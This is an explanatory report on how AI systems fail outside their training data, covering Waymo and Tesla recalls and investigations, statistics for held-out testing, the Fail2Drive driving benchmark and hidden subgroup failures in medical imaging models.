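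Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep the cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. These features had existed for some time, but the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September.

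On this account, the cars responded to the buses but then drove on because the new predictions triggered, at the wrong time, a rule meant for other situations. One part of the system had started to receive different inputs from another, much as a screening algorithm can receive different mammograms after a software upgrade to the X-ray machine. This wasn't distribution shift in the usual sense, because the buses and roads had not changed. For both cars and screening algorithms, tests after an update need to include the components that nobody changed, since the update can make those fail too.

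Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that they no longer prioritised avoiding obstruction over remaining stopped for a school bus. It knew of 12 traffic tickets related to the earlier behaviour and no collisions.

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update, at least one of them for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

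The November update could not have prevented this, because the car moved off on a person's advice. The car's question to that person suggests that the software had low confidence in what it had detected, despite good light and a bus with flashing lights and two stop arms. If so, recognition was also somewhat weak, although Waymo may have programmed its cars to seek confirmation near school buses. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Illegal passing is common among people too, and Waymo reviewed figures on it before deciding on the safety recall.

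In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a safety recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo had finished the update by that date, 17 November 2025 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026).

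The update may still have worked. Waymo replaced the faulty release after only about two months of wide use, whereas NHTSA could count later incidents for almost a year. Most incidents could therefore fall after the update even if they had become much rarer per week. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally, before and after the update.

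### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. On faster roads, cars with this defect might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The defect affected 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system.

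The car therefore detected the hazard, at least roughly, but responded badly. Cameras and lasers detect the water's surface more easily than its depth, so the software probably had to act on an uncertain estimate of the depth. Waymo doesn't explain why it would let a car continue when the depth is uncertain. Its engineers may have wanted to avoid stopping on a fast road, where another vehicle could hit the car from behind, but this is only a guess.

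NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the letter acknowledging Waymo's safety recall, describes cars that slow and then drive into standing water, but it omits that the software had detected the water. Waymo may therefore have needed a different rule for what to do after a detection, although a reader of the letter alone could reasonably conclude that it needed a better water detector.

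Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas that month because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. The April restrictions had apparently not been enough. They could only work where Waymo knew in advance that a road was likely to flood.

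### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Its cars entered closed lanes at least 24 times in 2026. Waymo described the 13 spring entries in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from two press accounts of a later filing, Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

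| Date in 2026 | Entries | Cause according to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April, Phoenix | 1 | Did not recognise ramp closure signs |
| 19 April, Phoenix | 5 | Did not recognise ramp closure signs |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | "Unusual circumstances" |
| 9 November | 3 | "Unusual circumstances" |

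The Phoenix cases are the clearest recognition failures in Waymo's reports. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to detect and respond to closures.

A month later in the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's explanation uses "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the cars had recognised the construction zone. Some may have detected it and still moved into the closed lane to avoid something the software ranked as more dangerous. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger who rode through a construction zone in May said that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

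Roadworks are difficult for any self-driving system that relies on a prepared map. Infobae explains that a sudden change to the road can make the map wrong, so the system has to use its sensors to interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals. A closed lane can also look much like an open one apart from a few cones, but require the opposite action. Software trained mostly on open freeway lanes could easily give those cones too little weight. This is a plausible case of distribution shift, but confirming it would require Waymo's training data.

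NHTSA's June 2026 letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, mentions a planned update to detect construction zones and avoid entering them. Waymo's fuller report says the new software was better at recognising the zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Because Waymo made all these changes together, it isn't possible to tell from the later results which of them worked.

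By autumn, Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. On 6 November, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo adjusted its operating conditions that day to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November.

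California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present in the construction zones. It also noted that the Burlingame incident had occurred despite the earlier corrections. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt, and it also suspended freeway service in its other markets.

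On 19 November, Waymo filed a new safety recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. The recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on the remedy the next day, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The phrase "unusual circumstances" is too vague to show whether the cars had failed to recognise the closures or had recognised them and entered anyway. The repeated failures show that a single software update was not enough. Keeping cars away from closures that Waymo knew about was not enough either, since a crew can close a lane that no schedule lists.

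### A police officer out of view

Waymo's second safety recall that day concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes the crash behind it, which happened on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Reuters also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

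The car recognised the officer's signal and acted on it correctly, but the software apparently stopped applying the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. Uber's software had a related weakness in 2018, when it stopped using a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label. Testing a model on single images of officers would miss this problem, because the correct action depends on what happened a few seconds earlier.

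Waymo finished updating the software for this defect on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the safety recall. AutoSpies attributes the delay partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how driverless cars should respond to manual traffic control.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. Unlike Waymo's driverless taxis, it requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies entirely on cameras, because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. During that change, Tesla introduced a degradation detector, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

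NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By 18 March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. It then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage of a defect investigation. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until just before the crash. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An estimated 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

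In those additional crashes, FSD did not detect the vehicle ahead or recognise that its own vision had deteriorated. This is a clearer perception failure than any of the Waymo cases except the missed signs in Phoenix. It also fits the description of covariate shift, since glare and fog change the image but not the need to brake for a stopped car ahead.

Distribution shift may not be the whole explanation, though. Glare may wash out part of an image so completely that no trace of the other car remains, and training couldn't help the model detect it. The system would then need to slow down, warn the driver in time or use another sensor such as radar. If the car is still faintly visible, training on more images with glare could help. NHTSA's summary doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

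Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on a fatal crash from November 2023. It later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it didn't yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. The count of nine may be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently. Tesla also announced in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras.

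In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train, validate and test two versions of the detector. It also requested the detectors' thresholds and their numbers of correct and incorrect warnings. These figures could help distinguish a model that had too few foggy examples from one that had enough but used a badly chosen threshold.

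The threshold is a plausible explanation because false alarms are a nuisance in a car, too. NHTSA asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, and whether those updates changed the number of missed detections. If Tesla made the detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms, drivers would also have received fewer warnings in real fog. Uber made a similar trade-off when it delayed its car's emergency response.

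Other questions concern whether drivers would have noticed a warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency also asked whether Elon Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" was accurate. A driver who believes the statement has less reason to watch for trouble in fog. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

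### Waymo's record against human drivers

Despite its repeated failures, Waymo probably has a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The most detailed published comparison is also by Waymo researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark.

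Peer review makes the methods more credible, but the researchers still worked for the company they were assessing. The comparison also depends on the human benchmark, which has to reflect the same kinds of roads and allow for minor crashes that people never report. Serious crashes are more likely to be reported, so the result for them is more convincing. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* provides a partial outside check. The newspaper analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The analysis did not compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers.

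A driverless fleet can have a low average crash rate and still perform poorly in a particular kind of scene. Suppose that human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 99 in ordinary traffic and one in a freeway construction zone. A driverless fleet covers the same distance and has 18 injury crashes in ordinary traffic and five in construction zones. It has 77% fewer crashes overall but five times as many in construction zones. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate for Waymo.

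Most of the failures described above would not affect Waymo's crash rate. The company reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour in its safety recall or from the closed-lane entries in the autumn. The rate would include the collision at the intersection in May and one in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Federal agencies are investigating the Santa Monica collision.

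Rates per mile also make failures in rare scenes look negligible. Waymo knew of 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks, in which its fleet would have driven roughly 15 million miles, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. But most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so the rate is a poor guide to what a car would do when it met one.

Another difference from human driving is that all the cars in a fleet run much the same software. If one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive is likely to make the same mistake, as five did on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. When a human driver misreads a closure, the drivers behind don't necessarily do the same. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without trouble and then fail many times in one place, so its past average is a poor guide to what will happen there.

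The average also depends on where the cars were driving. The Waymo study covers 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025, ten months before the company began offering freeway rides to the public, so it provides little evidence about construction zones on freeways. California's order required Waymo to leave the freeways but allowed it to continue on surface streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week across its markets.

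## Testing a model outside its training data

Most of the failures described so far were discovered only after a model was used with patients, machines or roads that its developers had not prepared it for. Developers can find many such failures earlier by keeping some conditions out of the training data and testing the model on them. How much the test reveals depends on which conditions they choose and how many cases they have for each.

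### Deciding what to hold out

Developers first list the changes the model will probably meet in use. For an imaging product, the list might include two makes of scanner, a software upgrade, and a screening population in place of referred patients. For a driving system, they can start from the operational design domain. They then keep the data for each change out of training, or at least score the model on it separately.

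Many developers instead split their images at random, which can inflate the result even within one hospital. If 1,000 patients have four X-rays each, and 80% of the images go to training and 20% to testing, the chance that a test image's three other X-rays from the same patient also land in the test set is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. For the other 99.2% of test images, the model has trained on the same patient. It may recognise that patient's ribs or pacemaker, and a chronic finding keeps the same label from one X-ray to the next. With invented accuracies of 95% for patients the model had trained on and 75% for new ones, the random split would give an accuracy of 94.8%. Assigning all of a patient's images to either training or testing removes the overlap.

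Video has the same problem because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Under the same 80/20 split, 96% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Separating whole drives helps, but two drives may cover the same street. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that more than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, lay within five metres of a training sample. In the same study, some models that draw a map of the road from sensor data lost more than 45 points of average precision, on a scale of 100, once training and test locations no longer overlapped.

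| Held-out unit | New to the model in the test | Usually still shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The image | Patients, scanners, hospital, period |
| Patients | The patient | Scanners, hospital, period |
| Scanner models | The machine and its image processing | Labelling habits, often the hospital |
| Hospitals | Patients, machines, staff, labelling habits | Often the country and period |
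| A later period | Patients, software updates, changes in practice | The hospital |
| Cities | Streets, vehicles, local driving habits | The car's own sensors |

The right row depends on the intended use. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients mainly needs to hold out data from a later period, but a company that sells to other hospitals needs to hold out whole hospitals, as Howard and colleagues did with their pathology slides.

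Held-out data also lose their value if developers use them to make decisions. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one that does best at the outside hospital has fitted its choice to that hospital. The Camelyon17 task in Koh and colleagues' benchmark avoids this by using three hospitals for training, a fourth to choose between versions and a fifth for the final test.

Results from one outside hospital may not hold at others, and even five hospitals are a small sample. Suppose a model would pass at only 55% of all hospitals. If its developers tested it at five hospitals picked at random, it would still pass at all five about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Five passes therefore can't rule out failure at nearly half of all hospitals, however many patients each one supplied. This is one reason for a hospital to run its own test before relying on a product.

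### Fixing the threshold and reporting each condition

The developers should choose the operating threshold on development data and keep it fixed during the test. If they adjust it on the test cases, they measure how well the model could have done with information that would not be available in a clinic or on the road.

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained small add-on models, called probes, to read a driving network's internal features and warn of danger ahead. It set the warning thresholds on one collection of simulated routes and applied them unchanged to two others. False alarm rates were similar, at 2.7% to 6.4% on the first new collection and 2.8% to 5.6% on the second. But the probes caught 69% to 72% of dangerous events on the first and only 50% to 68% on the second, depending on the driving network. Checking only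 false alarms would have missed this difference.

A test report should give the rates of false positives and false negatives for each test condition, and the number of cases behind each rate. It should also count the cases that the model rejected, such as the retinal photographs that Google's system rejected in Thailand. It can then give an average across conditions, if the weights match the mix of conditions expected in use.

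### How many cases are enough

Suppose a model finds 27 of 30 cancers on a new scanner. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 30 patients could easily have given a different figure. The textbook approximation for a 95% interval gives 79% to 101%, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval behaves better with small samples. For a measured share p̂ in n cases, and with z = 1.96, it runs between

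[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If a model detects 27 of 30 cancers in images from a new scanner, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 74% to 97%. The model may work well on that scanner, or it may be missing a quarter of the cancers. If it detects 270 of 300, the interval narrows to between 86% and 93%.

Comparing two machines takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a study needs about 200 cancers on each machine. At a prevalence of 1%, that means screening 20,000 women per machine. The Swiss mammography study had 130 cancers across three machines, so it could detect only large differences.

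Testing many conditions also makes it more likely that at least one will look bad by chance. If a model's true sensitivity is 90% everywhere, and a developer tests it on 30 cases in each of 20 conditions, there is a 78% chance that at least one condition will show a sensitivity of 80% or lower. A bad result in one small group is a reason to collect more cases from it, and developers who name the important conditions in advance are less likely to mistake chance results for real failures.

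When a model makes no errors in a test, we can still calculate an upper limit on its error rate. If the chance of failure in each encounter is p, the chance of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n when n is large. A car that stops correctly for all 300 school buses in a test could therefore illegally pass up to about 1% of the school buses it meets later.

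In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet must drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires observing roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

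Kalra and Paddock wrote when test fleets were tiny. Waymo has since reported more than 200 million driverless miles, so 275 million is no longer out of reach. But at its fleet's autumn 2025 rate of two million miles a week, driving that far would take more than two and a half years, and the calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout. The release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses was in wide use for only about two months. Miles driven before an update provide little evidence about a fault that the update introduces.

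All these calculations also assume independent cases. Ten scans of one patient contain less information than one scan each of ten patients. If n cases come in clusters of m, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 scans, ten from each of 30 patients, are equivalent to about 55 independent scans. The same problem arises with 300 passes through one junction, or when several cars with the same software reach the same closed lane on the same day.

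### From new countries to paired routes

Early driving tests moved a model to a new place. *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) took detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around cars and tested them on data from other countries. Accuracy fell drastically, mainly because cars are larger in the United States than in Germany. The detectors often found an American car but drew a German-sized box, which counted as an error under the scoring rule. A correction based on the average size of local cars closed much of the gap. A drop in the score can therefore have a simple cause, and a slightly wrong box size matters less to a driver than a missed car.

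Such tests measure perception but not how the car then acts. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, in which driving models control a simulated car in scenes absent from their training, such as roundabouts and hills. This is closed-loop testing, in which each action changes what the model observes next. But a roundabout differs from a training road in shape, location and traffic, so we can't tell from a crash there which difference caused it.

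*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, the simulator that most academic driving research uses. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic, but one adds something that was not in the models' training data. In one pair, a pedestrian crosses the road on the ordinary route and an animal crosses at the same place on the shifted route. If a model stops for the pedestrian but hits the animal, the location can't explain the failure.

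The changes fall into 17 scenario classes of four kinds:

- Behaviour classes need an unfamiliar action, such as waiting at a road that is completely blocked.
- Lateral classes need the car to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, or a familiar one in an odd position.
- Longitudinal classes need it to slow down or stop for something that looks unfamiliar, such as an animal or a stop sign partly covered by snow.
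- Robustness classes need no reaction, for example to roadworks in the opposite lane.

The main measure is the success rate, the share of routes completed to the benchmark's requirements. Researchers also report a driving score. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines this score as the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over the routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the success rate and driving score by taking the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

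### How far the models fell

All seven learned models did worse on the shifted routes. Their success rates fell by an average of 15 percentage points, a relative fall of 22.8%. SimLingo, which uses one camera and a language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. PlanT 2.0 fell from 85.0% to 58.0%, even though it receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator and does not have to recognise anything in an image. A rule-based driver that receives the same information, and that the researchers had extended to cover the new scenarios, fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the shifted routes are solvable.

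How far performance fell depended heavily on the kind of change. The table, from Gerstenecker and colleagues, gives the relative change in the harmonic mean for the four models that drove reliably on the ordinary routes.

| | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Lateral | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
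| Longitudinal | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Robustness | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

Some of the lateral results are strong evidence of shortcuts. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, even though it still received the sign's exact position. TransFuser++, which has both a camera and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign instead. Each model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular object that accompanies roadworks in CARLA, rather than to a blocked lane.

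In the behaviour classes, all four models crashed into a wall across the road, which in most cases had a picture of a road on it. SimLingo hit pedestrians walking in its lane in 87% of cases. For the wall, the blocked road and the walking pedestrians, the matched ordinary route has no obstacle, so part of the 53.6% fall may reflect the harder task rather than its unfamiliarity. Pairs that swap one object for another, such as the animals, isolate the effect of the shift much better.

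The results for braking and speed control are fairly encouraging. The models often braked for animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, but missed low ones, such as pigs and crocodiles, more often. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% when something covered part of the sign, but it had usually still recognised the sign and stopped, only too far from the line.

### Later results on the same routes

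Newer models do better on the shifted routes, but the gap between the two kinds of route has not closed. The table shows success rates from Gerstenecker and colleagues and from two later papers, *AutoAgent0* (2026) and *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Ordinary routes | Shifted routes | Fall in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | Gerstenecker and colleagues |
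| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | Gerstenecker and colleagues |
| SimLingo with RoG-DAgger | 80.0% | 66.0% | 14.0 | Zhong and colleagues |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 | *AutoAgent0* |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 | *AutoAgent0* |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | *AutoAgent0* |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10.0 | *AutoAgent0* |

BridgeDrive succeeds on more shifted routes than TransFuser++ mainly because it drives better everywhere. RoG-DAgger and AutoAgent0, which are additions to existing models, did reduce the gap. RoG-DAgger lets SimLingo drive in simulation and then trains it further on an expert's corrections, including some for the moments before a crash. AutoAgent0 leaves the driving model unchanged, checks each planned path against a set of rules, and looks for another manoeuvre if the path fails.

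RoG-DAgger's results for single scenario classes are also imprecise. The success rates for each class move in steps of 20 or 10 points, which implies five pairs in fourteen of the classes and ten in the other three. Its 20% success at the wall would then be one route out of five, with a Wilson interval from about 4% to 62%. The larger groups of classes are more informative. On the shifted routes, its harmonic mean rose from 31.2 to 62.0 on the behaviour classes but fell from 86.8 to 80.7 on the robustness classes. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model became too cautious near roadworks.

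*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. It added a layer of driving skills written in code to BridgeDrive, raising its success on shifted routes from 75% to 94%. But coding agents had revised those skills using 68 of the 200 routes in Fail2Drive, a benchmark whose rules prohibit training on its routes or scenarios. Although the neural networks stayed fixed, the system as a whole had adapted to the test.

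Huang and colleagues report the other 132 routes separately. On these, the success rate of AutoMoT, another driving model, rose from 68.9% to 94.7%. However, these routes probably include the same kinds of scenario as the 68, much as a random split puts images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. The version they froze before any revision on Fail2Drive gives a cleaner result. Over both kinds of route, it raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64.0% to 82.0%, and later revisions raised it to 89.0%. Most of the gain therefore came before the system had adapted to the benchmark.

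### What the scores and the simulator leave out

A car can crash and still get a fairly high driving score, because the score gives credit for distance covered. On the wall routes, SimLingo with RoG-DAgger had an average driving score of 68.5 despite failing four times out of five. Success rates can instead understate how well a model drives. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that when a car correctly stops at a gap too narrow to pass, measures based on reaching the goal count the stop as a failure.

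For example, in AutoAgent0's results, adding only the rule-based check to one driving model cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but its success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often stopped and did not move again. A test of a driving system should therefore report collisions and unnecessary stops separately. The check's strictness is another operating threshold. In a trial on 34 routes, the strictest setting eliminated collisions but left the car stuck on 12 of them until time ran out.

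Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. CARLA's graphics are only partly realistic, and the models had trained on a small set of simulated objects and scenes. A commercial system has encountered many more kinds of roadworks and may not depend on a single sign or cone, so the drops in performance measured in CARLA can't be used to estimate those in a real fleet. The researchers still argue that a model must be robust in CARLA to be robust in the real world. This is reasonable for a model trained in CARLA but less convincing for one trained on real camera images, which might fail in the simulator only because the graphics look wrong.

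More realistic simulators are becoming available. *AutoAgent0* also reports results on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic benchmark in which the best of eight models without extra help succeeded in 50.7% of scenarios. But even a photorealistic simulator contains only the hazards its designers thought to include, and its traffic behaves as they specified. It would probably not have included the remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Whether real glare leaves any trace of a stopped car in the image also depends on the actual camera.

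### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Testing a model outside its training data is expensive, but some evidence suggests that a test on familiar data could partly replace it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on familiar and shifted data. For several shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras, the models' rescaled accuracies on the two kinds of data fell close to a straight line, so accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data. Nearly all models lost accuracy under the shift, but their ranking stayed much the same.

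The driving results show a similar pattern. Across the seven learned models in Fail2Drive and five newer ones in *AutoAgent0*, the correlation between success on ordinary and shifted routes is 0.96. It is this high partly because the paired routes share roads and traffic, and partly because the twelve models range from very poor to very good. Among the seven models with ordinary success rates between 70% and 85%, the correlation is only about 0.45. PlanT 2.0 ranked first of those seven on the ordinary routes but fourth on the shifted ones. An ordinary test can identify a bad model, but it is a weak guide to choosing between good ones, which is the choice a buyer usually faces.

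Miller and colleagues also found only a weak relationship on Camelyon17's tissue slides. Koh and colleagues had already found that ordinary training on this task gave about 93% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals and 70% at the test hospital. Accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of about six points across training runs with different random seeds, which set arbitrary details such as the network's starting values and the order of the images.

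Models with the same test score can perform differently on new data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many different solutions often fit the training data and score equally well on an ordinary test. For example, one network may detect disease mainly from lesions and another partly from the look of a particular camera's images. If both features work equally well on familiar data, the networks get the same score, and which one the developer ends up with depends on chance. The difference appears only when a new camera makes the second feature useless.

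The researchers tested this with networks that differed only in their random seeds. Their diabetic retinopathy models performed almost identically on an ordinary test set but varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Skin-condition models with similar overall accuracy also varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set, though chance may explain part of that spread because smaller subgroups produce noisier results.

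The two findings are compatible. Accuracy on the line is a trend across models of very different quality, while underspecification concerns differences between models that score the same on an ordinary test. Underspecification matters more to someone choosing a product, because a published result for one network does not carry over to a retrained copy, even one with the same design, data and ordinary accuracy. Developers should train several copies, report how much they vary under each shift, and then repeat the shifted tests on the exact copy they intend to release.

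## Finding the subgroups that an average score hides

Testing on a held-out hospital or driving route exposes only the failures associated with that hospital or route. A model can also fail on a kind of case that is in the ordinary test data but has no label of its own, a problem called hidden stratification. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours, which look different and carry different risks. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested three ways of finding hidden stratification.

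### Rare, subtle and badly labelled cases

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected a model to do worse on subgroups that were rare, had less accurate labels, had subtle visual signs, or didn't fit a shortcut that worked for most cases. They used schema completion to look for the first three causes, in which a specialist lists the subgroups that matter and labels them in the test set. The much larger training set needs no new labels.

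Their first test used a hip-fracture model trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUC was 0.994, and it found 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The model had found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. These figures imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures were only 13% of the total. Sensitivity in both subgroups differed from the overall sensitivity by a statistically significant amount, but the size of the differences is uncertain. The Wilson interval for sensitivity to subtle fractures runs from about 76% to 96%.

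The second test used MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist had relabelled some of them by type of abnormality and found the original labels unreliable for one type in particular.

| Type of abnormality | Share of abnormal images | Share that the original label marked as abnormal | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal hardware | 11% | 85% | 0.98 |
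| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 0.76 |
| All abnormal images | 100% | – | 0.91 |

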